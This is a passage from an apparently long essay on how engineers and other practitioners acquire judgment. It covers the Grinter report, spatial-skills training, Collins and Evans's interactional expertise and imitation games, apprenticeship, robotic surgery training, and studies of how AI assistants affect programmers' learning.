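where *A* is the effective area of the antenna, λ is the wavelength and σ measures how strongly the target reflects. Because the distance appears to the fourth power, doubling the transmitter's power extends the range by only 19%. Doubling the diameter of the antenna makes its area four times as large, which doubles the range. An inventor without the formula might spend months building bigger transmitters before he found this out.

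Theory can also carry over between machines that look nothing alike. A weight of mass *m* on a spring of stiffness *k* vibrates at a frequency of

*f* = (1/2π) √(*k*/*m*)

and the current in a simple circuit oscillates at

*f* = (1/2π) √(1/(*LC*))

where *L* is the inductance and *C* the capacitance. The equations have the same form, so an engineer who understands why a bracket shakes itself loose at one engine speed can understand why a radio responds to one station. A mechanic's feel for brackets would not help him with the radio.

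The reformers' argument goes wrong if it assumes that students will make such connections because the equations allow it. *Grinter Got it Right* (Robinson and Faulkner, 2025) cites Faulkner's finding that engineering courses made little use of the calculus their students had learned, and mostly needed only its simplest parts. Robinson found that later introductory circuits textbooks used less of the physics of electricity and magnetism than those written before 1955. Schools had given up workshop time to teach theory, much of which their courses then didn't use.

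The wartime laboratories are also an imperfect guide to what an undergraduate should study. They had large budgets and some of the country's best scientists, who might have outperformed ordinary engineers whatever either group had learned at college.

### What the Grinter committee recommended

In 1952 Solomon Cady Hollister, Cornell's dean of engineering and president of the American Society for Engineering Education, appointed a committee to review engineering education as a whole. The committee, chaired by L. E. Grinter, sent a draft to every accredited engineering programme, received comments from committees at 122 institutions, and published its final report in 1955.

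Many engineers now blame that report for the loss of practical training. Issues in Science and Technology's *Stuck in 1955, Engineering Education Needs a Revolution*, by Sheryl Sorby and two other leading engineering educators, puts it bluntly: after Grinter, theory replaced hands-on work. Robinson and Faulkner reply that schools ignored much of what the committee had recommended. The committee wanted to give roughly a quarter of the degree to mathematics and basic science, a quarter to engineering science and a quarter to engineering analysis and design. The rest was for the humanities and other courses. Their comparison shows how far practice departed from the plan:

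| Part of the degree | What the committee wanted | What commonly happened |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Some in every semester of the last two years, taught through cases | Much less design, and more solving of ready-made mathematical models |
| Laboratories | A few experiments that students devise themselves | Set experiments, and fewer laboratory courses at some schools |
| Engineering science | Six core subjects, not necessarily in separate courses | A separate course for most of the subjects |
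| Mathematics | Enough differential equations to solve physical problems | A long calculus sequence, little of it used later |

Money explains some of these differences. When enrolments fell, some schools spent less on laboratories and cited the report to justify it. An open-ended experiment also takes more of a professor's time than one with a set procedure, and a calculation is easier to mark than a design. In *The other re-engineering of engineering education, 1900-1965*, Seely (1999) also concludes that schools altered the reformers' plans as they carried them out.

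The committee still bears some responsibility. Its members wrote that lessons in current practice would "always be of limited use" because practice changes so quickly, and a dean who wanted to close a workshop could quote this without distorting it. Accreditation inspectors also made the list of six sciences more rigid than the committee intended, since some expected a course in each. The committee's reasoning applies better to knowledge of particular machines than to judgment. A student who learned to survey at Purdue's camp used instruments that would soon be obsolete, but she might also have learned to distrust a reading that did not fit the others.

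By the 1960s Hollister himself and Eric Walker, the president of Penn State and another early reformer, were unhappy that engineering science had drifted away from real design and from industry. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *the big ferment in engineering education* reports that Hollister's successor at Cornell, Dale Corson, wanted great engineers to come and teach design, and adds that a university would probably have to pay them a great engineer's salary.

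### Bringing design back

Schools have since restored some practical work, usually through a *capstone* project, in which a team of final-year students designs something and often builds it. Harvey Mudd College in California has had teams working on problems for outside sponsors since the 1960s, and most American programmes now have a project of some kind. *Stuck in 1955* calls the typical capstone tinkering around the edges. A capstone worth 6 of a degree's 128 credits makes up less than 5% of the student's work, while the Grinter committee wanted about a quarter for analysis and design.

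Some programmes have changed more. In 2000 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and three Swedish universities founded CDIO, which stands for "conceive, design, implement, operate". Its members plan the whole degree around the life of a product or system. Students design and build at least two projects, a basic one early on and a more advanced one later. They can use what went wrong in the first when they design the second, which they couldn't do if their only project came at the end of the degree.

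Accreditation also changed. *Setting the Standards for Engineering Education* (Akera, 2017) traces how American engineers have argued over the proper standard for a degree. By the 1990s, inspectors from ABET, the American accrediting body, checked in detail which subjects a programme taught and for how long. Under new rules, Engineering Criteria 2000, which became compulsory in 2001, a programme instead had to show what its students could do. The rules listed eleven abilities, including designing a system to meet a need, working in a team with people from other fields, and understanding the effects of engineering on society.

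Lisa Lattuca, Patrick Terenzini and Fredericks Volkwein evaluated the new rules for ABET in *Engineering Change* (2006). They surveyed more than 4,000 students who graduated in 2004 and more than 5,000 people who had graduated in 1994, from programmes at 40 institutions. Both groups rated their own abilities at the time of graduation. The 2004 graduates gave themselves higher ratings on all nine of the study's measures. The gap was 0.8 of a standard deviation for awareness of social and global issues, nearly 0.5 for applying engineering skills and for working in groups, and only 0.07 for applying mathematics and science. (A standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely people's scores are spread.)

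These results show no sign that students' mathematics weakened as they gained the new skills, but they are poor evidence that the graduates had better judgment. The 1994 graduates were looking back after ten years of work, which may have taught them how little they knew when they started. The 2004 graduates had not yet had that experience, so they could easily overrate themselves. The survey also had no comparison group of programmes that kept the old rules, because every accredited programme had to change. Other things changed between 1994 and 2004, including the software students used.

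### Can schools teach people to see?

Ferguson believed that schools could train the visual thinking they had neglected, and psychologists have tested part of this claim. In a typical test of *spatial skills*, people see a drawing of a block and pick which of five other drawings shows the same block rotated. *The Malleability of Spatial Skills* (Uttal et al., 2013) combined 217 studies of spatial training. Training raised scores by an average of 0.47 of a standard deviation compared with control groups, enough to move a person from the middle of the untrained group to above about 68% of it. The gains generally lasted in studies that retested people later, and they extended to spatial tasks that the training had not covered. The control groups also improved considerably, mainly because people do better on a test the second time, so a study without a control group could report a large gain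 from training that did nothing.

Engineering students need to use spatial skills outside the test. In 1993, Sorby, who later helped write *Stuck in 1955*, and a colleague at Michigan Technological University started a course for first-year engineering students with low scores in mental rotation. The university later made the course compulsory for students below a cut-off score, which let Sorby and colleagues estimate its effect by comparing students on either side of the cut-off, after adjusting for their starting scores. They reported in 2013 that students who took the course gained in both spatial skills and calculus grades. This is much better evidence than a comparison of volunteers with everyone else, but it comes from one university and shows the benefit only for students who started with weak spatial skills.

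Strong students may gain less. David Miller and Diane Halpern (2013) randomly assigned 55 high-achieving science and engineering undergraduates to twelve hours of spatial training or to a control group. The trained students did better on spatial tests soon afterwards. They also scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on physics examinations, but no higher in other science courses. Eight months later the researchers found no difference in spatial skill between the groups, though with so small a sample they could have missed a modest lasting benefit. Zachary Hawes and colleagues (2022) combined 29 studies of children and young people and found that spatial training raised mathematics scores by an average of 0.28 of a standard deviation.

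Povinelli (2025), in *Integrating Visual Thinking into Design Education*, describes teaching that is closer to what Ferguson had in mind, and Ferguson's book is one of the course texts. Students sketch in blank notebooks, study how the eye and brain work, and build things by hand. In one exercise they design a single object that can pass through round, square and triangular holes and block all the light in each. One solution is a cylinder as tall as it is wide, with two sides sliced away so that it narrows to an edge at the top. It looks round from below, square from the front and triangular from the side. Students who could not picture the answer often found it by pushing clay through the holes.

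Povinelli has used these methods in eight year-long school courses and ten university courses, with about eight to twelve students in each class. His evidence consists of observations, students' work, interviews and course feedback. Many students said they had become more creative or better at solving problems, and one engineering student said no other course had taught these skills. Such comments can help a teacher learn which exercises engage students, but they cannot show that the students' visual thinking improved, or that it would not have improved in an ordinary design course. Povinelli also taught the method he was evaluating, and students in a small, friendly class may not want to disappoint their teacher.

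The controlled studies therefore support Ferguson's claim that people can learn to picture objects better, at least in the short term, but they do not test whether this improves engineering judgment. The graduate in the opening example could not have discovered that her beam was too flat at the ends by rotating a block in her mind, because she needed to know what a beam with loose ends ought to look like.

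### A test for a decline in judgment

Researchers could measure judgment more directly by giving engineers 20 design files, 10 of which contain a planted error such as a wrong end condition. They would need to count false alarms as well as errors caught. Suppose graduates of a practical programme reject 9 of the faulty designs and 5 of the sound ones, while graduates of a theoretical programme reject 7 faulty designs and 1 sound one. The practical group catches more errors but is right about only 14 files, compared with 16 for the theoretical group. An office where a second check takes little time might still prefer the practical group.

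Nobody can now give this test to a fair sample of engineers who graduated before the schools changed, since nearly all the survivors are over eighty. Old records might help, because schools dropped their practical courses at different times. A state highway department, for example, might have kept its checkers' notes on bridge designs from the 1950s to the 1970s. Suppose the notes showed serious errors rising from 6 to 9 per 100 designs among designers from schools that made the change in 1960, and from 6 to 8 among those from schools that waited until the 1970s, perhaps because bridges were becoming more complicated. The change in schooling would then account for at most one of the first group's three extra errors, although anyone who looked only at that group would blame it for all three.

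A university today with more applicants than places on a project-based degree could admit students by lottery. With about 175 graduates in each group, researchers would have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 of a standard deviation on the 20 files. They should test everyone at graduation and again after five years of work. If the project-based group led at first and the others caught up, Thurston would have been right that employers can finish an engineer's training. If the gap remained or grew, what schools had left out would matter a great deal.

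## Can people who do not practise a field judge its work?

Engineers who become managers soon have to judge work they could not do themselves, as do the regulators who license power stations, the officials who allocate research money and many of the scientists who review papers. Harry Collins and his Cardiff colleague Robert Evans think outsiders can learn to judge such work well by talking with practitioners for long enough, even if practitioners leave much of their knowledge unspoken.

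### Doing the work and talking about it

*Contributory expertise* is the ability to do the work of a field, such as welding a hull or building a laser. *Interactional expertise* is fluency in a field's technical language without the ability to do its work. Collins coined the second term in the late 1990s, when he noticed that he could discuss physics with gravitational-wave physicists but could not do their calculations or help build their apparatus.

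Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, argues that managers, peer reviewers and committees all depend on this fluency. He sat in on high-level meetings about gravitational-wave research at the US National Science Foundation. People there talked, and at most reported how somebody's calculation had come out, but nobody calculated anything or ran an experiment. Practitioners are in a similar position for most of their own field, because each does only one or two of its many jobs. A physicist who designs mirror suspensions learns what the data analysts need by talking to them.

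In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) rely on what they call the separation principle. A community cannot have a language for tennis unless some of its members play, but one person can learn that language from players, and come to understand the game, without ever holding a racket. In Collins's earlier example, talking lions would have no concept of a chair like ours because their knees do not bend as ours do, but a talking lion cub raised among humans would learn to recognize chairs. If the principle is right, an outsider can acquire a group's collective tacit knowledge through conversation alone.

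Their *strong interactional hypothesis* holds that, in principle, no test that uses only language could distinguish a person with full interactional expertise from a practitioner. The hypothesis is about understanding, and Collins and Evans agree that nobody learns to play tennis by talking. They call it a bold conjecture and admit that in 2007 they did not really believe it. It is also hard to refute, because someone who fails the test may not have had enough conversation, and hard to confirm, because someone who passes may have learned something by watching.

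### An argument about noise

In 2000 Collins had a heated argument with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, the American project to detect gravitational waves. LIGO's detectors were to have arms 4 kilometres long, and its scientists had tested the method on a prototype with 40-metre arms. Collins took the side of Bob Spero, a disaffected LIGO scientist, who thought the team needed to do more research on noise in the prototype before trusting the large detectors.

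A gravitational wave changes the length of each arm by a tiny fraction, called the strain:

*h* = Δ*L* / *L*

Here *L* is the length of the arm and Δ*L* is the change in that length. Barish said that noise in the prototype had already been reduced to the equivalent of a movement of about 10⁻¹⁹ metres. That noise hides strains smaller than about 2.5×10⁻²¹ over 40 metres, but only those below about 2.5×10⁻²³ over 4,000 metres, so the large detector would be a hundred times more sensitive. On this argument, the extra length would provide all the remaining improvement in sensitivity, leaving no room for an unknown source of noise.

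In his notes on the transcript, Collins challenges readers to work out what he should say next. He asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, in which a mirror sends escaping light back into the detector. Barish said it had not. The large detectors would need it because they required more light to reduce the noise from the random arrival of photons, so they would not simply be longer copies of the prototype. Collins asked whether the new arrangement could bring noise of its own. "Of course," said Barish, but he called this technical noise, which was boring and took hard work to remove, as distinct from fundamental noise. Collins replied that LIGO's previous director had reported unexpected noise whenever the arrangement changed.

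Collins had found an unstated assumption in the director's argument, as the senior engineer did in the graduate's beam model. But he was defending a case that Spero and others had already worked out, so the exchange does not show that he could have found the weakness by himself. His notes also mistakenly give LIGO's target of 10⁻²¹ as a displacement rather than a strain. Making the arms longer improves the strain a detector can sense, not the displacement. The mistake does not affect his argument and may come from editing, but someone who had to calculate with the number would probably have caught it.

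Collins did not think that arguing well entitled him to a say in the decision. Barish had to act on his own judgment and take responsibility for it, whereas Collins wrote of himself that "nothing turns on what I think". LIGO detected its first gravitational wave in September 2015, after an upgrade, so noise did not stop the project from succeeding. The detection does not show whether more work on the prototype would have saved time.

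### The imitation game

To test for interactional expertise, Collins and Evans adapted the parlour game that inspired Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence. A judge from a particular group sends written questions to two hidden people. One belongs to the group and answers naturally, while the other pretends to belong.

*Experiments with interactional expertise* (2006) reports the first tests, which were on colour-blindness and perfect pitch. Colour-blind people hear others talk about colour all their lives, so they should be able to pass as people with normal vision. People with normal vision seldom hear the colour-blind discuss their experience, so they should do worse at passing as colour-blind. For example, they tend to assume that colour-blind drivers read traffic lights by the position of the lamps, and colour-blind judges know that this is a mistake. People with perfect pitch, who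 can name a note by ear, are also a minority, though one with an extra ability. They should pass as ordinary listeners more easily than ordinary listeners can pass as them.

Collins and Evans (2016) report in *A thousand words is worth a picture* that judges with normal vision did no better than chance at spotting colour-blind people who were pretending to see colour normally. The paper reports a similar pattern in other groups who live among the people they imitate.

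They then tested blind people, hoping to find where the strong hypothesis failed. Blind people pretending to be sighted did much better than sighted people pretending to be blind. One judge asked how accurately a person could see whether a tennis ball had touched the line or landed a millimetre or two out. A blind participant replied that players are rarely level with the line, and that even a line judge could not see a difference of one millimetre.

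It is a good answer, but it may not have come from conversation alone, since a blind person can learn by touch how small a millimetre is and work out the rest. The participants had also been able to see until early childhood, so Collins and Evans told the judges to ask only about adult life. They concede that the experiment was not perfect.

### Passing as a physicist

Collins also took the test himself, answering seven questions set by a gravitational-wave physicist (Collins 2016, *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*). Another physicist in the field answered the same questions. Nine more then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was by Collins. Seven could not tell which was which, and two chose Collins as the physicist. *Faking it for physicists* (2006), a news report from the time, gives the same figures.

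The rules helped him by banning mathematical questions, and the organizers edited out obvious signs of style. All nine judges read the same seven pairs of answers, so this was a single test of one unusually well-prepared man.

A second test in 2015 is more useful, because Collins asked several kinds of people to mark the answers as well as to write them. The test had eight questions, such as how a laser ten times as powerful would change a detector's sensitivity at different frequencies. Markers scored each answer from 1 ("does not know") to 4 ("knows"), for a maximum of 32. The other physicists who answered were astronomers and astrophysicists from the specialists' department, and the social scientists knew Collins's work on the field.

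| Who marked the answers | Specialists' score | Other physicists' score | Social scientists' score | Collins's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 | 17 | 25 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 27 | 23 | 20 | 27 |
| Two other social scientists | 19 | 17 | 19 | 20 |
| Collins | 23 | 13 | 11 | 28 |
| A physicist from another university | 25 | 18 | 18 | 19 |
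| A second physicist from another university | 19 | 18 | 19 | 17 |

The specialists again rated Collins almost as highly as one another. But anyone who has to rely on outside judges needs to know how well each marker separated the specialists from the social scientists. The specialists scored the two groups 10 points apart, and Collins scored them 12 points apart. The two social scientists who did not know the field scored the groups equally. One of the outside physicists scored them 7 points apart and the other saw no difference, so training in physics did not guarantee that a marker could recognize an expert in this branch of it.

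The astronomers averaged about 2.4 points per answer, not far above "unconvincing". The best of them had learned about the field from seminars, popular articles and papers they read for peer review and policy committees. The group was too small for the exact scores to mean much, but the result casts doubt on the assumption that a scientist from a neighbouring field makes a competent reviewer.

### How fluency fades

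By 2015 Collins was going to only about one physics meeting a year, and this affected his marking. He marked specialists down on a question about which sources of noise a detector avoids by going underground, because he thought their answer was wrong. After many inquiries he found that he was wrong.

The question involved gravity gradients, which are small changes in the gravitational pull on a detector's mirrors. Collins had learned that they came mainly from wind changing the density of the air, so a shallow tunnel would help. Over the next ten years, physicists decided that the air mattered little and that the serious problem was tiny ripples in the ground. Avoiding the ripples would mean digging much deeper, and there were other ways to compensate for them. Collins estimates that with up-to-date knowledge he would have given the specialists about two more points.

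This kind of error is dangerous in a judge because Collins had good reason to trust the knowledge that led him to reject correct answers, whereas a complete outsider may know that she is guessing.

Collins thinks he also lost his knowledge of whom to take seriously, which is harder to recover. By 1996 other physicists had come to reject Joseph Weber's early claims to have detected gravitational waves. That year Weber published a paper linking his results to bursts of gamma rays, and when Collins asked physicists in the field about it, he found that he was the only one who had read it. An outsider could not have told from the paper that they had stopped believing Weber. In 2015 the automatic screening system of a physics preprint server still found nothing odd about it. When LIGO made its first detection that September, Collins saved emails from 45 people over two days and roughly knew only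 20 of them. He thinks he would have known about 40 a few years earlier.

Ignoring a discredited author saves time, but it would also mean missing a correct paper if he ever wrote one. Officials have a harder problem, as in 1992, when Weber told his representatives in Congress that his own, much cheaper detectors made the LIGO type a waste of money. Collins thinks decision-makers in that position have to rely on mainstream scientific institutions because they cannot assess the claim themselves.

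### Too strict, or not strict enough?

Plaisance and Kennedy (2014), in *A Pluralistic Approach to Interactional Expertise*, object that the imitation game, which tests whether someone sounds like a practitioner, sets the wrong standard for interactional expertise. They think outsiders are valuable for perspectives that practitioners lack, and that the test may exclude the people a field most needs to hear. They would go back to Collins and Evans's first definition in 2002, which required only "enough expertise to interact interestingly with participants".

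Collins and Evans reply that they never required anyone to pass the game. They suggest other checks, such as how long a person has spent talking with specialists and whether she knows which papers they ignore. But they refuse to loosen the definition as far as Plaisance and Kennedy want. Their example is the parents who believed the MMR vaccine had caused their children's autism. These parents had strong views and a huge stake in the question, but that gave them no understanding of whether the vaccine was the cause.

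Both sides have a point, because supplying evidence and assessing it are different jobs. The member of the public who complained about the visible sag in the Hartford roof did not need to be fluent in structural engineering for the complaint to be worth hearing, but deciding whether the sag was dangerous required expertise.

In *Clarifying interactional and contributory expertise*, Goddiksen finds the distinction useful but the definitions vague and inconsistent. Goddiksen separates the ability to pass an imitation game, "imitational expertise", from the ability to work with people in another field, who may attach different meanings to the same terms. Goddiksen also argues that people can gain basic interactional expertise from classes and written sources, without much contact with leading practitioners. In *Bringing tacit knowledge back to contributory and interactional expertise*, Reyes-Galindo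 and Duarte (2015) reply that readers can pick up vocabulary this way, but not the sense of which papers and problems matter. Weber's paper supports them on this. But part of their reply is true only by definition, because they include immersion in the meaning of interactional expertise. Researchers could test how far a diligent reader could get.

Rodrigo Ribeiro, who had helped run the first imitation games, came to criticise the idea from the opposite direction. In a 2016 paper with F. P. A. Lima, he argued that there was no example of anyone gaining this fluency from talk alone. Collins, for instance, had visited all the detectors. Collins and Evans reply that seeing the work is an efficient way to learn its language but not a necessary one. On most of these visits, Collins saw little more than a tourist would: concrete covers, steel tubes and screens he could not read.

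Their best example concerns a detector in Tokyo with unexplained noise. Many people blamed stray light bouncing off the inside of the tube that carried the laser beam. Collins's host told him that this was wrong, because knocking the tube did not change the output. Collins later repeated this argument to LIGO's project manager, Gary Sanders, and changed Sanders's mind. Collins cannot remember whether he had knocked the tube himself, and says it makes no difference. The story shows that an outsider can carry a technical argument from one laboratory to another. It is weaker evidence that talk is enough to judge a field's work, since Sanders already knew a lot about large detectors and could judge whether the argument made sense.

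### From sounding right to judging well

Someone who passes an imitation game understands a field as its members do, including their mistakes. Collins accepts this, since he holds that a person can be an expert in astrology as much as in astronomy. A sociologist who spent ten years among astrologers might pass as one and still be unable to predict anything. An outsider in the 1930s who could talk fluently with bridge designers would probably have agreed with them that a moderate wind would not endanger the Tacoma Narrows Bridge. In a young field such as AI alignment, researchers often disagree about which proposals are promising, so there may be no settled view for an outsider to learn.

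Fluency probably helps most in deciding which problems are worth funding. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte suggest that an experienced outsider like Collins could be better than a physics graduate student new to the field at identifying a relevant problem, though perhaps not a relevant solution. But a funder could become more fluent without getting better at choosing, because results take years to arrive and she seldom finds out what rejected projects would have achieved.

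Catching a bad design often takes a calculation, such as the hand check that could have exposed the error at Sleipner, and the imitation game does not test calculation. A manager who could discuss finite elements fluently might never do such a calculation, but she could ask whether anyone had. Interactional expertise matters more when she has to judge the answer. At Hartford, for example, a manager would have needed enough of it to see that the engineers had not really explained the sag.

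An organization can keep its judges fluent in a field by sending them to spend time with practitioners. *Trading zones revisited* (Collins, Evans and Gorman, 2017) describes how gravitational-wave physicists sent members to learn how astronomers think, so that those members could speak for the astronomers when the physicists planned joint observations. A regulator could do the same with the companies it inspects. But inspectors who learn to talk like the engineers may also learn to accept what the engineers accept, as people at NASA came to accept eroded O-rings. It would be sensible to rotate inspectors between companies and to have someone outside the group repeat the most important calculations.

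## How apprentices learn what masters do not say

People who have to do the work usually learn it by working beside someone who already can, though an outsider may learn to judge a field by talking to its practitioners. Someone writing a manual has to guess which mistakes readers will make, while an expert standing next to a learner can see his mistake and correct it while he still remembers what he did. The learner can also see things the expert would never think to mention, such as which gauge she glances at before she starts a machine.

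### Starting at the edge of the work

In *Situated Learning* (1991), the anthropologist Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger argued that people learn a practice by taking part in it. They called this *legitimate peripheral participation*. It is legitimate because the group accepts the newcomer as someone who belongs, and peripheral because she begins with small tasks at the edge of the work. According to New Learning Online's *Lave and Wenger on Situated Learning*, she absorbs the group's ways of acting and thinking as part of becoming a member.

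Lave studied tailors in West Africa, whose apprentices help make real garments from the beginning. *Cognitive Apprenticeship* (Collins, Brown and Holum, 1991) describes the order in which they learn. (This is Allan Collins, the education researcher, not the sociologist Harry Collins.) An apprentice first sews pieces that someone else has cut, and later learns to cut them himself. He makes drawers, which have straight seams and few pieces, before blouses, which have curved seams and a collar. By the time he cuts cloth, he knows where each edge has to go. The order also limits the damage he can do, because he can unpick a bad seam but a bad cut wastes the cloth.

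The master may do very little deliberate teaching. Talking About Organizations notes that Lave and Wenger did not equate this kind of learning with formal apprenticeship. Their cases include midwives in Yucatán, who learn over many years within their families, and members of Alcoholics Anonymous.

Artyom's *Stories from "Situated Learning"* collects four successful apprenticeships from the book *Situated Learning* and its one failure, the training of meat cutters. In some supermarkets, the apprentices worked at a wrapping machine where they could not see the experienced butchers cutting meat. Their work was useful, but it taught them little about cutting. Small tasks therefore help apprentices learn only if they can see the larger job and eventually do it.

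These cases show how people learn particular trades, but not whether they would learn faster another way. Some of what the tailor learns may be collective tacit knowledge in Harry Collins's sense, such as how neat a seam has to be before customers accept it, but somebody could have told him which edge goes where.

### Bringing an expert's thinking into view

A tailor's apprentice can watch the master's hands, but an engineer who is checking a calculation mostly sits still. Allan Collins and colleagues proposed *cognitive apprenticeship*, in which experts deliberately make their thinking visible. It has six methods. Suppose that the senior engineer from the steel beam case wants to teach the graduate to check computer analyses of floors:

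- *Modelling*: The engineer checks an analysis aloud while the graduate watches. Before she opens the results, she says how far she expects the longest beam to sag, and why.
- *Coaching*: The graduate checks the next one while the engineer watches and gives hints, such as "What do the drawings show at this end?"
- *Scaffolding*: The engineer checks the loads herself, so that the graduate has only the supports to worry about. She then hands over more of the job each time, which Collins and his co-authors call *fading*.
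- *Articulation*: The graduate explains why she accepts a result. If her only reason is that the program gave no warnings, the engineer has learned what to teach next.
- *Reflection*: They check the same analysis separately and compare notes. The graduate finds that the engineer added up the total load first, while she began with the stress in each beam.
- *Exploration*: On a new project, the graduate decides for herself which analyses need checking and how to check them.

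Watching comes first because it gives the learner a picture of the whole job. She can then concentrate on carrying out each part, understand corrections, and judge her own progress when she works alone. The hint about the drawings, for example, will mean more to the graduate if she has already seen the engineer compare them with the supports on the screen.

It also helps if the expert does not know the answer in advance. Alan Schoenfeld, who taught mathematical problem solving, asked his students to bring difficult new problems for him to solve in class. They could then see him try an approach, get stuck and decide whether to give it up, which textbook solutions usually leave out.

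The best results that Collins and his co-authors report come from reading lessons. A teacher and a group of four to seven children took turns summarizing a passage, asking questions about it and predicting what came next. The children's comprehension scores rose from about 40% to 80%, and had fallen only slightly eight weeks later. This suggests that some of what good readers do without thinking can be taught to several people at once. But an engineer judging an unusual roof may never get the quick, clear feedback that a reading test gives.

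Articulation and reflection also consist largely of putting knowledge into words. An advocate of codification could use both methods and give the next graduate a record of what the engineer and the graduate say.

### Who teaches doctoral students?

In a research laboratory, the official master is the supervisor. Feldon, Litson and colleagues (2019), in *Postdocs' Lab Engagement Predicts Trajectories of Ph.D. Students' Skill Development*, tested whose involvement predicts what students learn. They recruited 336 people who had started doctorates in biology at 53 American universities in 2014. Each year for four years, the students submitted something they had written alone, such as a draft paper or a thesis proposal. Two blinded raters scored it for 12 skills, including forming testable hypotheses, using proper controls and recognizing a study's limitations. In their second year, the students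 also reported who in their laboratory took part in activities such as designing experiments and discussing current ideas in the field.

Students were more likely to improve steadily over the four years if postdocs (researchers who recently finished their doctorates) took part in the laboratory's discussions (odds ratio 4.2, 95% confidence interval 1.6 to 11.1). The mere presence of postdocs made no significant difference, and neither did supervisors' mentoring or laboratory activities.

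Feldon and colleagues describe such results as "over 4 times as likely", but an odds ratio of 4.2 usually corresponds to a smaller difference in likelihood. Suppose 20% of students improve steadily in laboratories where postdocs stay out of discussions. Their odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.2 gives odds of 1.05, or a probability of 51%. Students whose postdocs join in would be about two and a half times as likely to improve steadily.

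The study also found odds ratios of 5.1 for postdocs and 4.5 for senior students when the outcome was moving up to a higher skill group, or staying in the top one, between the third and fourth years. Only about 20 of the 297 students in the final sample (7%) did so, so these odds ratios could easily change in another study.

The researchers tested 78 possible predictors, though they corrected for the risk that some would look important by chance. Scores were missing for 31% of students in the first year and 57% in the fourth. Laboratories where postdocs speak up may also be better run or attract better students. The same problem affects claims about the pupils of Nobel laureates. The result does not show that supervisors are useless, because if nearly all of them join in discussions, there are too few silent supervisors to compare them with.

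The writing samples could not measure how well students handled equipment, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Biomedical Ph.D. Students Enrolled in Two Elite Universities in the United Kingdom and the United States Report Adopting Multiple Learning Relationships*, 26 of 32 students said they got their technical knowledge mainly from postdocs or more senior students. This is probably because the head of a large group is often elsewhere when an experiment fails, while a postdoc is working at the next bench.

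### When the expert no longer needs help

Apprentices often get to practise because the expert needs their help. Matt Beane (2018) saw what can happen when that need disappears by comparing robotic with traditional surgery for more than two years. He observed hundreds of operations at five American hospitals and interviewed surgeons and trainees at 13 others.

A traditional open operation usually takes four hands, so a trainee surgeon, or resident, has to take part. With a robot, the senior surgeon can control all the instruments from a console while the resident watches from a second one. *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines* (Beane, 2020) describes a resident who would be lucky to operate for 15 minutes of a four-hour procedure. If she makes a mistake, the surgeon can tap a screen and take back control in front of the whole team. In UC Santa Barbara's *Shining a Light on Shadow Learning*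 (2020), Beane says that residents get "ten to twenty times less practice" than in traditional surgery. Green, Mahuron and colleagues interviewed 24 robotic surgeons in 2017 and found that the teachers had mastered surgical techniques before the robot, whereas residents have to learn both at once.

In his doctoral thesis, *Operating in the shadows*, Beane reports that "only a very few" residents became confident and competent with the robot. InsideHook's *Med Students Are Not Getting Trained Well in Robotic Surgery* reports his estimate of at most one in five, even at leading hospitals. He based the estimate on observation and interviews, so it is less precise than a test of surgical skill would be. The other residents still finished their training with permission to use the robot on patients.

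Unlike the apprentice meat cutters, the residents could see the skilled work very well, on their screens, but they hardly ever did it. The few who succeeded found practice by other routes, which Beane calls *shadow learning*. They specialized in robotics early, at the expense of their general training. They rehearsed on simulators and studied videos of operations. They also operated with little supervision, sometimes under surgeons who knew less about the robot than their usual teachers did and were therefore less likely to notice mistakes. In April 2026, Porterfield, Podolsky and colleagues wrote in *Structured Resident Training in Robotic Surgery* that surgeons still had no consensus on how to train residents with the robot.

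Beane reports a similar case from an investment bank that Callen Anthony of New York University studied. Junior analysts pulled data from software, and senior partners used it to value companies. One group ignored this division and let the juniors help with the analysis. The work took longer and contained mistakes that were hard to catch, but the juniors learned how to value a company from start to finish. They also discovered that different software packages sometimes gave values billions of dollars apart for the same company. Graduates in an engineering office risk not learning how to carry out a whole analysis if they only prepare the input and never help to interpret the results.

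### Learning with an AI assistant

A programmer who asks an AI assistant for finished code may also watch the work without doing it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how this affects learning. They randomly divided 52 programmers into two equal groups and gave them up to 35 minutes for two tasks using Trio, a Python library new to all of them. One group could ask a chat assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

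The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference that would arise by chance about once in a hundred times if AI had no effect. Anthropic gives the average scores as 50% with AI and 67% without, though its chart and the gap in points both suggest about 65% for the group without AI. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be chance. The largest gap in scores was on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and fixed them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned.

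Results also varied with how people used the assistant. Four participants who had it write everything averaged 39%, while seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%, about the same as the group without AI. But these groups are tiny, and participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts might have learned more anyway.

Participants took the quiz straight after the tasks, so it is weak evidence of their skill a month later. They had instructions to work as fast as they could, which may have encouraged them to hand the work to the AI. More than half had been coding for at least seven years, so the results may not apply to beginners. Newer AI systems can do far more of a programmer's job unaided, and Shen and Tamkin expect this would reduce learning further.

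Anthropic also points out that the study did not compare help from AI with help from a person. A colleague who takes over the keyboard might do just as much harm. In terms of cognitive apprenticeship, the programmers who delegated everything had scaffolding that was never gradually withdrawn.

Later work mostly agrees. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people on logic puzzles before and after a phase when they could ask AI for help. Their unaided skill grew less when the help replaced their own reasoning, but participants chose when to ask, so the help may not have caused the difference. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 and compared their online practice with entry to contests that ban AI. The patterns are consistent with qualifying rounds admitting people who use AI alongside practice and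 excluding those who use it instead of practising. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) concludes that experiments repeatedly find better performance with AI but unchanged or weaker skill without it, depending on how the help works. It does not claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale.

### What apprenticeship costs

Beane's senior surgeons had a good reason to keep the controls. Robohub describes an expert who removed lymph nodes in ten minutes and a resident who struggled for forty minutes to do the same. If the extra half hour shrank steadily to nothing over 40 operations, the resident would need ten extra hours of operating time to learn one step of one procedure, and patients would be under anaesthetic for those hours.

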